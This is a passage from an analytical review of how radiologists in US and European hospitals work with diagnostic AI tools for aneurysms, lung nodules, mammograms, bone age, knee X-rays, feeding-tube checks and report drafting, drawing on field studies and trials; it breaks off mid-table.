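Tests on past cases also don't show how much a tool could add to readings made under normal working conditions. Researchers at Northwell Health, a US hospital group, tested this for brain aneurysms, bulges in weakened artery walls that can burst and bleed. In an earlier reader study described by Diagnostic Imaging, AI had brought junior radiologists' accuracy at finding aneurysms closer to that of senior radiologists.

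The Northwell researchers ran an Aidoc tool on 3,856 CT angiograms, scans that show the blood vessels, while radiologists read the same scans for ordinary patient care. According to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026), the radiologists did not see the AI's results, so the study measured what the AI could have added, not how much radiologists gain when they use it.

The AI had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a positive predictive value of 78.2%, compared with 71.8% and 92.7% for the radiologists. It found 55 aneurysms the radiologists had not reported, which would raise the number detected by 39%. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection*, adds that the radiologists found 30 aneurysms the AI missed, and that 46 of the 101 findings made only by the AI were false alarms.

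These figures fit a total of 195 aneurysms, of which the radiologists found 140 and the AI found 165. The radiologists, the AI or both found each one, so the total seems to exclude aneurysms that both missed, and the true sensitivities are probably lower.

When the AI flagged an aneurysm that the radiologist had not reported, it was right 54% of the time. It would be a mistake here to dismiss all such alerts, as the teleradiologists in the brain-bleed survey seemed inclined to do. If Northwell's radiologists accepted only half of the correct alerts, detection would rise by about 20% instead of 39%. The extra aneurysms detected were mostly small, and many aneurysms never cause symptoms, so some patients would get years of follow-up scans without benefit.

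The potential gain also depended on where the patient was. Among inpatients, the AI found 18 extra aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found four extra aneurysms and raised more than four false alarms. A hospital that switched the tool off for outpatients would give up only those four of the 55 aneurysms.

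## Three AI tools in three departments of one US hospital

How much an AI tool adds in daily work depends on what radiologists do when it disagrees with them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied this in three departments of a US hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists work through over 1,000 cases, some with AI and some without, and held 33 interviews. Because Urbanside is a teaching hospital, radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud to students while the researchers took notes.

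### How each tool entered the reading

The chest department used AI to look for nodules on CT scans of the lungs, and the breast department used it to look for signs of cancer on mammograms. The hospital had bought both tools years earlier as add-ons from large vendors, which had since updated them. The children's department used AI to assess bone age, the maturity of a child's skeleton, which helps doctors decide whether to give growth hormone. A research institution had developed this tool, and the department introduced it in 2018.

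In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's. None of the tools gave reasons.

| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CT, in many thin slices | Four flat and four 3D images | One X-ray of the hand |
| What the AI showed | A circle around each suspected nodule | A symbol on each suspicious spot | An age in years and months, already in the draft report |
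| Workload | High, with pressure to be quick | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight a day, among 40 to 50 other examinations |
| Other evidence | Neighbouring slices, contrast settings, earlier CTs | Earlier mammograms, medical record, sometimes ultrasound | A textbook of standard X-rays |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examine the spot, then accept or overrule | Glance at it and dismiss it | Look at the same images again and keep their own answer |

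The AI and the radiologist disagreed in most of the cases the researchers watched, but a disagreement could be minor. A single extra circle on a CT scan counted as one, and the bone-age tool gave ages to the month while the radiologists used whole years. In published tests, the bone-age tool had agreed with radiologists more than 95% of the time on whether a child's bone age was normal. The normal range is wide, so the tool and a radiologist could choose different ages and still agree that the child's bone age was normal. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier account of the same fieldwork, describes an 18-year-old whose bone age the tool put at 17 years 4 months and the radiologist at 19, both within the normal range.

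### Why unexplained results raised doubt

When two radiologists disagree, one can ask the other why. Lebovitz describes a breast radiologist who was worried about a mass that a colleague considered benign. The colleague said to open the image from 2012 and zoom in. The mass had the same even shape then, which persuaded the first radiologist.

Radiologists couldn't have that conversation with the AI tools. One breast radiologist saw that the software had marked some calcifications (flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) but not others that looked identical. The radiologist had no way to tell whether the software had detected a real difference or made a mistake.

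The bone-age tool unsettled radiologists who had considered the task easy. One who often disagreed with it wondered, "maybe it's just me and I don't know how to read bone ages". Others suspected that it gave too much weight to the wrist, which they had learned to trust less than the fingers. Lebovitz and colleagues found that the algorithm could produce maps of the areas that most influenced its answer, but Urbanside had not installed that function. Like the heat maps in the AI4XRAY prototype, these maps would have only partly explained the tool's answers.

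### How chest radiologists checked the AI

The lung tool was just as opaque, but chest radiologists regularly used its results in their final judgements by examining each marked spot themselves. They zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices to tell nodules from blood vessels. A vessel can look like a nodule on one slice, but it continues through the next ones, while a nodule ends abruptly. They also changed the contrast to judge how dense the spot was and, if the patient had earlier CTs, checked whether it had grown.

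When the tool circled three spots that one radiologist hadn't expected, the radiologist added two to the diagnosis as nodules and rejected the third. Another quickly recognised two marks as pieces of bone jutting into the chest. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the radiologists were examining the scan rather than the tool. They didn't need to know why the tool had drawn a circle if they could tell whether it contained a nodule.

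The kind of help each department needed probably mattered too. Chest radiologists were most unsure about finding nodules, because hundreds of small white spots on a CT can be normal tissue. A circle around a possible nodule helps directly with that. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to spot it. A symbol on the image helps little with that decision, especially when it marks a scar or an old calcification that the radiologist has already seen and dismissed. A bone age estimate gives the radiologist no spot to examine. When the tool estimated a boy's bone age at nearly 10 years and the radiologist had said 8 to 9, she went back to the same X-ray and textbook, learned nothing new and kept her answer.

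### What checking cost

Nobody timed the checks at Urbanside. One chest radiologist thought they were worth the extra time. Another, whose AI results failed to load, messaged and then phoned a technician, and started a different case while waiting.

Even short checks of the AI's suggestions add up for breast radiologists. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites an experiment by Mehrizi and colleagues in which readers took 89 seconds when they correctly overruled a wrong AI suggestion, compared with 79 seconds on average. Ten extra seconds per patient adds about 17 minutes to a day with 100 patients, and a check as thorough as the chest department's would take longer. The AI gave an opinion on every patient, including the easy cases, whereas radiologists ask a colleague only when they are unsure.

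Ignoring the AI may also have led to an unnecessary visit for one patient. Breast radiologists did not drop a concern when the software marked nothing. One radiologist called the patient back for more images of a spot that the AI had left unmarked, and a second radiologist judged it benign. One case without long-term follow-up is weak evidence, though, and a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary visit.

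The tool had some influence in the children's department. Lebovitz reports that radiologists changed the AI's bone age in over 68% of cases, by between one month and two and a half years. Some of the smallest changes may have been rounding. One radiologist had started to report ages in years and months, as the tool did, and explained, "I guess I've been doing that since the AI started doing it". The extra precision is doubtful because the standard textbook has only one image per year for most ages.

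### What the comparison isolates

Only one department regularly used its AI tool, and factors common to all three departments can't explain the difference. The radiologists belonged to the same profession, worked in the same hospital under the same law, and read the images before seeing the AI's result. The researchers found similarly positive attitudes to new technology in each department, and none of the three tools explained its results.

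The remaining explanations are the task, the tool and the working routine, and the study can't separate their effects. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the tool reduces uncertainty, how much time radiologists have, and how much other evidence they can consult. All three favoured the chest department over the breast department. Separating their effects would require studying something like a breast department with twice the time per patient.

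The tools may also have differed in accuracy. The researchers relied on published tests and did not measure how often each tool was right at Urbanside, so the breast radiologists may have been correct to dismiss theirs. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues found no established benefit from such software, which supports their judgment. Hospitals still had a reason to buy it, because the US government had required insurers since 2003 to pay for its use.

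The result for the chest department is also less certain than it looks. In 2019, Lebovitz wrote that both chest and breast radiologists rarely changed a diagnosis because of the AI. The 2022 account may be more reliable, since the 2019 one covers only about 500 decisions, half as many, and takes most of its quotations about dismissing the AI from the breast department. But neither paper counts how often chest radiologists changed their minds. The 2022 paper quotes one who said the tool sometimes finds things "you just couldn't see". In what seems to be a fuller version of the same remark, from 2019, she first says that she takes its output "with a grain of salt" because it marks normal things. The chest department probably did use its AI more than the others, but it is hard to say how much more.

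The two accounts also differ on seniority. In the earlier one, senior radiologists sometimes skipped the AI when rushed and trainees used it more earnestly, but in the later one, seniors and juniors used the tools similarly. The later study counted only qualified radiologists and senior fellows, which might explain the difference.

### Expert labels as the standard of accuracy

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), a second study at Urbanside, also covers the bone-age tool. It followed 23 managers, mostly radiologists, for 11 months as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had high published scores but disappointed when the hospital tried them on its own cases. The scores below are areas under the curve or similar measures.

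| Tool | Published score | Developers' reference answer | Reference answer in the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts, revised by a specialist | One senior specialist |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
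| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy | One radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist |

Some failures were obvious, as when the brain tool included half the scalp in its outline of a tumour. But when the managers looked for the causes of other disagreements, they began to doubt the reference answers, or labels. One tumour outline by their own expert had patchy areas, and specialists had several accepted ways of drawing a tumour's edge. For bone age, no outside test can show which radiologist is right.

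A high score against such labels can mislead even if the developers calculated it correctly. Suppose experts are right in 85% of yes-or-no cases, which fits the error rates of 10 to 20% that Lebovitz and colleagues cite, and a tool matches the experts 95% of the time. The tool is right 90% of the time if the experts were wrong in every mismatch, but only 80% of the time if they were right in every mismatch. A perfect tool would match the experts only 85% of the time, so it would score ten points lower than the tool that copies most of their mistakes. Because the score measures agreement with experts, the tool may look worse at a second hospital simply because radiologists there learned a different method.

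Experts may also label images under worse conditions than they normally work in. The managers found that the radiologists who read mammograms for one developer had not been shown the patients' earlier images, to match the information the AI had. At Urbanside, skipping the earlier images would have been malpractice.

This argument also counts against the hospital's own pilots. The published scores for both breast tools were based largely on biopsies or follow-up, which are better evidence than the opinion of one radiologist, which settled most cases in the pilots. The tools' poor results there may reflect that radiologist's judgment as much as the software's accuracy.

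The managers decided mainly by how serious an error would be. They took the brain tool further because their existing way of measuring tumours was so poor, and the triage tool because a wrong flag would only change the order in which radiologists read scans. The bone-age tool also went ahead. The future of the two breast tools remained unclear, partly because the ultrasound tool required radiologists to draw boxes around each abnormality.

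Comparing AI with radiologists' opinions is still common. *Beyond chronological age* (Schön, Meißner and colleagues, November 2026) compared a commercial bone-age tool with radiologists' reports on 1,516 X-rays. Such a study can measure agreement, but it can't show which is right when the tool and the radiologist differ.

### Newer tools and later studies

The observations at Urbanside are seven years old, and the lung and breast tools come from even older product lines. Little later fieldwork is available for comparison. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, notes that most studies still test algorithms in isolation.

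Some newer models do give reasons. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes one that writes out its reasoning, but only two radiologists tested it, on ten cases. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, researchers in Seoul found that good explanations from language models helped readers accept correct advice but could also make them rely on wrong advice. Readers with more expertise seemed somewhat less likely to be misled.

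Evidence on lung clots in CT scans partly fits the pattern seen in Urbanside's chest department. Goldsmith-Pinkham analysed how 148 radiologists responded to alerts. The typical radiologist hovered over the image that triggered the alert only 32% of the time, yet radiologists accepted 84% of the clots the AI flagged. They may have checked the scan without using the AI's image. Brain bleeds fit the pattern less well. Radiologists can also scroll through the slices of a head CT, but almost none of the teleradiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues trusted the AI over their own reading. Being able to check an alert is evidently not enough if too many alerts are false.

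A randomised trial at six US centres found that AI made bone age assessment faster and more accurate, a benefit that the fieldwork had not found. *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs* (Ridley, 2021) reports that 93 radiologists read 792 X-rays with AI and 739 without it. Their estimates differed from those of a panel of four experts by an average of 5.36 months with AI and 5.95 months without it, and the median reading time was 102 seconds with AI and 142 seconds without it. Radiologists at Urbanside had said that the tool slowed them down. They may have noticed the disagreements more than the quick cases, or radiologists in the trial may have saved time by starting from the AI's answer.

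Accuracy fell at one of the six centres, where radiologists more often changed a good AI answer for the worse. They were also more accurate than those at the other centres, so they had less to gain. In an accompanying editorial, the radiologist David Rubin called the overall improvement in accuracy too small to matter clinically. Saving 40 seconds on each of Urbanside's seven or eight daily bone ages would also free only about five minutes a day.

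## Lung, bone and breast imaging tools in daily use in European hospitals

The chest radiologists at Urbanside could use a tool that gave no reasons because they could check each mark themselves. In Europe, three groups of researchers have studied what such checking involves and who does it. Farič, Hinder and colleagues (2023), in *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system*, interviewed staff at British hospitals that adopted Veye Lung Nodules early. This is the CT tool from the Rotterdam study of reading time. Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024), in *Invisible to Machines*, studied a chest X-ray tool and a mammography tool, apparently in France. Galsgaard and Buch, in *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, followed radiographers and radiologists at two Danish hospitals.

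| Tool | Place and time | Task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules on CT | UK, 2022 | Find, classify and measure nodules | Mostly interviews |
| Chest X-ray | Apparently France, 2019–2020 | Label findings on emergency X-rays | About 20 hours with three trainees, plus interviews |
| Mammography | Apparently France, 2019–2020 | Score suspicious areas | Five interviews by video |
| Knee X-ray | Denmark, 2022–2023 | Grade osteoarthritis, which decides who gets an MRI scan | Shadowing and interviews |
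| Breast screening | Denmark, 2022–2023 | Replace one of two readers in low-risk cases | Shadowing and interviews |

### Learning a nodule tool's blind spots

Veye runs in the background of the PACS. When a radiologist opens a chest CT, the tool has usually already marked the nodules and calculated their volumes. With older detection software, radiologists had to start a separate program and look up the patient again, and often they didn't bother.

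Farič and colleagues held 39 interviews: 22 with hospital staff, 12 with patients who had no experience of the tool and 5 with outside experts. They also observed some of the work but don't report for how long, so most of the evidence is what people said about their own practice.

A consultant at one hospital had learned that the tool could miss big lesions near the centre of the chest, where the large blood vessels meet the lungs, and that it performed poorly on lesions inside the central airways. Radiologists who know this search both areas themselves. Another radiologist knew that the tool sometimes outlined blood vessels or harmless thickened patches on the lining of the lung, and ignored those marks. Users needed at most three months to get to know the tool, and could test it on the same standard cases they used to audit their own reading.

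Radiologists save time only if they skip some of their own checks. An interventional radiologist at a second hospital had stopped doing the most detailed checks, trusting the software to find "basically everything that looks like a nodule". Nothing suggests that this radiologist missed anything, but the trust would be misplaced in the two areas that the first consultant described. The hospitals were not sharing figures on missed nodules or false alarms, so a radiologist could check less carefully in areas that a colleague elsewhere had learned to search.

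Farič and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that experts use the tool selectively and responsibly. That may be true of the people they studied, but the developer's project manager supplied the first contacts, and 27 clinicians never answered the invitation.

There is less evidence on novices. Experienced radiologists worried that colleagues who knew the British guidelines less well would order follow-up scans for every nodule the tool marked, but nobody reported seeing this happen. One consultant instead expected AI to let less specialised staff reach the same answers as experts. A radiographer said the tool might prevent follow-ups, because some radiologists recommend another scan without measuring a nodule's volume, and the specialist team then measures it and discharges the patient. The tool supplies the volume at the start, but this helps only if the person writing the report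 uses it.

Chest specialists used the nodule volumes to recommend a follow-up suited to the patient, whereas a general radiologist might only note that there was a nodule. That fits the Rotterdam study, in which chest specialists saved far more time than general radiologists, because a tool that measures nodules saves little time for someone who wasn't measuring them.

Even within one hospital, the tool's output could be valuable or useless depending on when it arrived. One consultant said that having the nodule volumes ready "massively cuts down the time". A trainee at the same hospital, when on call, tries to report inpatient scans as patients come off the scanner. The tool hasn't finished by then, so the trainee measures any nodules without it.

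Some of the variation between hospitals had technical causes. One hospital's head of imaging systems said the process worked automatically about 95% of the time, and that during outages it depended on mobile signal, which was weaker at some sites. At another hospital, a communication problem with the PACS delayed the launch by about a month. At a third, a system upgrade disrupted the configuration and made the tool perform worse. The developer also adjusted sensitivity and specificity for each site, so the tool might mark the same scan differently at two hospitals. Farič and colleagues collected no accuracy figures, so they can't say how large these differences were. Their hospitals also paid nothing per scan during the trial and had unusually close support from the developer, so a hospital that buys the tool later may have a harder time.

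### What the software never receives

Anichini and colleagues watched trainees read emergency X-rays with an AI tool. The trainees' hospital was the first in the country to use the tool on patients. An Indian team had developed it mainly to find tuberculosis, which is common in India. On one X-ray, the tool reported tuberculosis because of cavities in the lung. Other diseases also cause cavities, and the trainee ruled out tuberculosis after reading the patient's history and the emergency doctor's notes, which mentioned a hospital stay for pneumonia.

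The trainee would have taken the label seriously in a coughing patient from a region where the disease is widespread. A smaller share of alerts is correct where a disease is rare, so a label that justifies further tests in an Indian clinic may be little more than a distraction in a French emergency department.

On another X-ray the lungs were very large, which can be a sign of emphysema. The tool classified the image as normal. The trainee did too, but only after checking whether the patient had come in with breathing trouble or was just tall and thin. Sometimes the trainee saw something that wasn't on the tool's list. On one image that the tool classified as normal, the trainee noticed small white dots that suggested a chronic condition, which the emergency doctors had also mentioned.

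Breast radiologists gave a longer list of information that the mammography tool lacked. They go to biopsy sooner if the patient has a family history of breast cancer. They tolerate some abnormalities in a young woman that would worry them in an older one. One said that certain cancers look exactly like normal gland tissue and are recognizable only because they grow between one mammogram and the next. Another examines the patient first, feels for a lump wherever the image shows a white area, and asks about fever, because a mass can be an abscess.

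The most common result of this missing information seems to have been false alarms about scars. The tool scores each examination up to 10, and it often gave a 9 or 10 to women who had a scar from an earlier operation. A radiologist who knows about the operation can dismiss the score quickly. But specialists follow many such women for years, and a high score gives the radiologist almost no information about these patients.

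Anichini and colleagues call this side of the work "undatafiable", which seems too strong. A hospital's computers usually hold the patient's age, operations and earlier images, and developers could build software that uses them. Veye already compares a scan with the previous one. Other knowledge is harder to build in. One radiologist sometimes calls a patient back because something doesn't fit, but can't explain what. Software could use this knowledge only if somebody first put it into words.

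Radiologists also know which colleagues will read their reports, and they decide what to include accordingly. One radiologist, at a hospital without AI, left very small nodules out of a report because mentioning them might have alarmed the ordering doctor and led to unnecessary action. For a pancreatic tumour, a radiologist would describe exactly how far it touches the nearby vein, since surgeons need that to decide whether they can operate. Software that marks every small nodule makes it harder for radiologists to use their judgement about which nodules to leave out, and it does not help them decide what surgeons need to know about a tumour.

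### Trusting a tool that marks nothing

Radiologists most welcomed the mammography tool when it settled a small doubt. One radiologist at a private hospital sometimes wanted an extra image because of a slight asymmetry, but skipped it if the tool had marked nothing there. She, or possibly a colleague in the same position, could also tell an anxious patient that the AI had found no high probability of cancer. At Urbanside, by contrast, breast radiologists had remained concerned when the software marked nothing.

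Whether a radiologist can safely dismiss a small doubt when the tool marks nothing depends on how well the tool detects faint lesions. Suppose that 2% of these doubts are cancer and that the tool leaves 90% of harmless spots unmarked. If it marks 80% of the cancers, the absence of a mark lowers the chance of cancer from 2% to about 0.5%. If it marks only 40% of cancers this faint, the chance is still 1.3%, and the radiologist has skipped further imaging for very little reason. Because a tool's published sensitivity averages over easy and hard cancers, it will usually make the absence of a mark seem more reassuring than it is.

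Trainees using the chest X-ray tool were afraid of never learning to read X-rays without it. The tool showed its result beside the image, in green for normal or red for abnormal, and some trainees looked away and closed the window until they had formed their own opinion. This may make their readings less accurate. Anichini and colleagues cite research in which doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate than those who saw it after forming their own opinion. But practising without the tool could still be worthwhile for someone with thirty years of reading ahead.

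### Radiographers who give the diagnosis

In Denmark, AI let radiographers take over a task from another profession. Patients with knee pain had often waited a long time for someone to read their X-rays. Under the new procedure at the first hospital that Galsgaard and Buch studied, a radiographer takes the X-ray and sends it to the software, which grades osteoarthritis (wear of the joint) within 25 seconds. The radiographer then tells the patient the result. If the software finds no osteoarthritis, the patient gets an appointment for an MRI scan within two hours.

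On the first day, a supervising senior radiographer disagreed with the software's diagnosis of osteoarthritis and stopped a colleague from passing it on. A senior radiologist also saw no osteoarthritis, so they sent the patient for an MRI. The colleague had understood that the software read knees as well as a senior radiologist and was now unsure what the job involved. It was unclear whether radiographers should check the readings, which they had no training to do, or whose diagnosis they were giving to patients.

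Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe what appears to be the same incident from the hospital team's point of view. The software was meant to assist a human reader, but the hospital used it alone to sort patients, and a specialist read the X-rays later. In an earlier external test, it had been wrong in 13% of cases, about the same as human readers. At that rate, the chance of at least one error in the first ten patients is 75% (1 − 0.87^10). The team lost confidence in the whole project after a single mistake, though they had good reason to expect one in the first days.

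They then asked staff what error rate was acceptable in reading knee X-rays. The 44 people in the analysis would accept an average of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI. The incident may have influenced their answers, but the tool the department was using had about twice the error rate they would accept from AI.

The managers considered having a radiographer or radiologist confirm every result, but dropped the idea because the software was supposed to save staff time. The official procedure didn't change, but the radiographer from the first day began taking "an extra look" at each X-ray, comparing it with the software's written explanation and asking a senior colleague about strong disagreements. Others did the same, and each patient took longer. The radiographer enjoyed learning to read knees, while a colleague with over 20 years of experience felt insecure about the new responsibility.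 The software also marked things unrelated to osteoarthritis, and nobody had decided what radiographers should do about those.

One manager insisted that radiographers "definitely make the decision" about what happens next but "do not make the assessment" of the image. These are hard to separate, because deciding to follow the software means judging that it is right. The software's instant grade was useful to radiologists because it left them more time for complicated scans, but radiographers had to check and explain it without the training or authority of the people who used to make the diagnosis.

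### Reading a mammogram after the AI

Before the second Danish hospital introduced AI, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram independently. The AI then replaced the first reader for mammograms it rated as having a low risk of cancer. Two radiologists still read the others and could consult the AI's marks.

One radiologist noticed that the second reading was no longer blind. The screen shows who read first. If it was the AI, the case must be low-risk, and if it was a colleague, there is probably something to find. This radiologist now tended to zoom in on the AI's marks and check them for errors, instead of reading the whole image with an open mind. A second reading protects patients because the second reader may notice what the first one missed, which is less likely if the second reader looks mainly where the first one did.

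Radiologists disagreed sharply about having the AI as first reader. One with ten years of screening experience felt reassured to see it listed in that role and considered it "much safer than the junior radiologist readers". Another, with more than thirty years of experience, considered it a waste of time and often ignored it. This radiologist feared becoming a "machinist serving the NT-AI" (the paper's term for AI built for one narrow task) and being blamed for its decisions. The head of department said that responsibility always lies with the doctor, but radiologists were still unsure what would happen if both they and the AI missed a cancer.

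A third radiologist began rechecking every area the AI flagged after examining a patient whose large cancer two colleagues had overlooked, although the AI had flagged the area. The patient came back only because the colleagues had seen something else in the same breast. The radiologist now spends much longer on each image. Nobody counted how many of the rechecked flags were cancer, so it is not known whether the extra time is worthwhile.

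After a year, the head of department found that the AI was handling so many cases that trainees were missing practice they needed. The department head then limited it to low-risk cases so that trainees could work on the more complex ones. Trainees therefore keep the cases from which they learn the most about cancer, but they may still get too little practice in recognising the many forms of a normal breast.

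### One radiologist's recalls and the Danish figures

The radiologist who had noticed the loss of blind reading also reported recalling more women for further tests, especially when the AI gave a middling score, even without seeing anything suspicious. Yet recalls in the Danish screening programme fell by about 20% with AI, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The figures may come from other hospitals, or the radiologist's impression may be wrong. Both could also be true of the same hospital, because one fewer radiologist now checks each low-risk mammogram, and the resulting drop in recalls could outweigh some extra caution with other mammograms.

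Shadowing and interviews are a good way to find out why a reader hesitates over a middling score, which a recall rate can't show. They can't establish how often this happens or whether women are better off. Judging the benefit to women requires counts of cancers, unnecessary tests and later illness, and a comparison with women screened without AI. None of the three studies followed patients. Observers can also help explain differences in recall rates, because they can see where staff set the threshold and how they resolve disagreements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that recalls rose in some programmes and fell in others, apparently depending on these two factors.

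For *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) visited five departments and held 34 interviews with staff as part of a randomised trial of chest X-ray prioritisation. Staff generally thought the prioritisation worked, but how useful they found it depended on the local workload, so an average across all five departments would hide this variation.

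## Reporting practice: feeding-tube checks and AI-drafted reports

Doctors in the intensive care units of University College London Hospitals (UCLH) often act on a chest X-ray days before its official report arrives. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024; journal version 2025), Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues looked at how AI might help with a very common task there, checking where a feeding tube has ended up. The lead researcher, who works for Microsoft, shadowed a junior doctor for four shifts (47 hours) and interviewed eight doctors, four nurses and three reporting radiographers, who are qualified to write reports on X-rays. None of the 15 interviewees was a radiologist. The researchers described five hypothetical AI tools and asked staff how they would use them, so the study can't show that any would work.

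### Who checks the tube, and when

A nasogastric tube carries food or medicine through the nose into the stomach. If it slips into the airway, the feed goes into a lung, which can kill the patient. The National Health Service (NHS) calls this a "never event", meaning that existing precautions should always prevent it. Thieme and colleagues cite studies in which up to 3% of tubes ended up in the airways, with complications in up to 40% of those cases. The UK uses about a million tubes a year, so at those upper limits about 12,000 patients a year would have complications.

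Staff at UCLH estimated that two feeding tubes in intensive care had gone into a lung within six weeks, a rate of about 17 a year. They notice nearly all of these before feeding starts. Even a perfect tool would therefore prevent very few never events at one hospital, and a trial there would take many years to detect the difference.

A nurse inserts the tube and tries to draw up fluid. If the fluid is acidic enough, the tube is in the stomach. This works in only 8 to 10% of intensive-care patients, partly because many of them take drugs that suppress stomach acid, so a doctor usually has to order an X-ray. A radiographer brings a mobile machine to the bed, and the image appears on its screen at once. The doctor and the radiographer may spot a misplaced tube on the screen, but under hospital policy nobody can start feeding based on that check alone. The radiographer first has to plug the machine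 into the hospital's computer system to send the image to the PACS, sometimes after X-raying several more patients. A nurse then tells the doctor that the image has arrived, and the doctor opens it and fills in a form with six questions, such as whether the tube passes below the diaphragm. If the answers are satisfactory, the nurse can start feeding.

Meanwhile, the image joins the worklist for an official report. The hospital aims to report X-rays of acutely ill patients within 12 hours, but a report can take more than a week. Intensive-care doctors don't wait for the report, and some never look at it. One reporting radiographer wondered whether there was any point in reporting "something that's three days old and that they're already using".

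AI built into the radiologist's reporting software would change little here, even if it always marked the tip of the tube correctly. By the time the radiologist reported the image, the patient would have been fed through the tube for days or a doctor would have moved it. Reporting radiographers had been the first to notice a misplaced tube a few times, but only because nobody on the ward had looked at the image yet.

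### At the machine, on the ward or at the reporting desk

| Where the AI's result appears | Who can act on it | Benefit if it works | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine | Radiographer and bedside doctor | Staff correct the tube within minutes | Access to the machine maker's software; radiographers may not approve feeding |
| Alert to the ward | Intensive-care doctor | The doctor looks sooner and more carefully | The image may not have been uploaded; other wards have different rules |
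| Reporting worklist | Reporting radiographer or radiologist | Misplaced tubes get a report first | Intensive care has usually acted already; few people report at night |

The machine is the earliest of the three and the only one that would work in much the same way on every ward. A reporting radiographer called the radiographers who take the images "the only constant", because one is present for every tube X-ray, day or night. An English training programme aims to qualify all of them to decide whether a tube is safe to use. That would remove one obstacle to using AI at the machine, but it would also reduce the need for AI there.

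An alert to the ward fits how intensive care works now. Suppose that 3% of tubes are in the airway and that the software has 95% sensitivity and specificity. For every 1,000 tubes, it would raise 77 alerts, about 28 of them correct. Two false alarms for each real one would be tolerable, because looking again takes a minute and a mistake can be fatal. The one or two misplaced tubes that raise no alert are more worrying. Junior doctors told Thieme and colleagues that they like to have a colleague confirm the position, but at night the others may all be busy with an emergency. A tired junior doctor working alone then has the most to gain from an alert, but is also the most likely to assume that feeding is safe if there isn't one.

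Moving misplaced tubes up the reporting worklist is nearly useless in intensive care but could be valuable on the stroke wards of the same hospital. Stroke patients usually go to the imaging department, so no ward doctor sees the image on the machine. Junior stroke doctors aren't allowed to judge these X-rays and have to wait for a senior colleague or the official report. One stroke doctor thought prioritisation would be "extremely helpful". A hospital that tested it only in intensive care would probably reject a tool that could help its stroke patients.

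Wherever the tool is used, it would have to handle patients with unusual anatomy. In people with a hiatus hernia, which is common after 50, part of the stomach has moved up into the chest, so a correctly placed tube can look misplaced. Earlier stomach surgery causes a similar problem. Software that analyzes only the image might raise the same false alarm every time such a patient is checked.

Staff complained much more about delays than about reading the X-rays. A radiographer covering two kinds of imaging leaves tube checks until last, and a doctor who needs an X-ray shortly before the shift changes may leave it for the next team. None of the five tools would make a radiographer arrive sooner. A mobile machine that sent its images wirelessly would remove one of the delays without any AI.

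### AI that writes the first draft

Report-drafting software is designed to shorten the reporting step. Imaging Technology News noted in July 2026 that few tools address the everyday inefficiencies that take up radiologists' time, but that is changing quickly. The company Rad AI projects that it will supply reporting software for more than 80 million US examinations a year, or 20% of the market, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026).

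Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, tested a drafting system they had built at Northwestern, a US group of 12 hospitals. The model produces a draft in about three seconds. Radiologists open the draft in their usual reporting software, then correct and sign it.

Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used the model's drafts for 11,980 X-rays, mostly of the chest. The researchers compared these with the last 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used the model. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. The saving of 29 seconds has a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Colleagues who didn't use the model were no faster than before, so a general speed-up in the hospitals is unlikely to explain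 the change.

The study was not randomised, however, and radiologists chose whether to use the draft template. If they tended to use it for simpler X-rays, some of the saving comes from the choice of cases. The total saving is also unclear. The paper reports just over 63 hours, but 29 seconds on each of 11,980 X-rays comes to about 98. Physics World reported a drop from 79 to 67 radiologist shifts, which fits the higher figure if a shift lasts eight hours. Perhaps the statistical model behind the average gives more weight to radiologists who used the drafts only occasionally.

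Huang and colleagues found no loss of quality, but one of their two measures could hardly have detected one. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones. *RADAR* (2026), a test set for software that reviews radiology reports, puts discrepancies at about 3 to 5% of routine readings. At that rate, each group would contain 360 to 600 discrepancies, so almost none are formally corrected. For the other, better measure, radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and rated the two kinds about equally. But with 400 reports of each kind, a rise in serious errors from 4% to 6% could easily go unnoticed.

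A much larger comparison points to an improvement. On 30 November 2026, Aidoc, which also makes the lung-clot tool used in Chicago, released preliminary results for its drafting software, First Read. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports had been written with it. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives these figures:

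| | Without First Read | With First Read |
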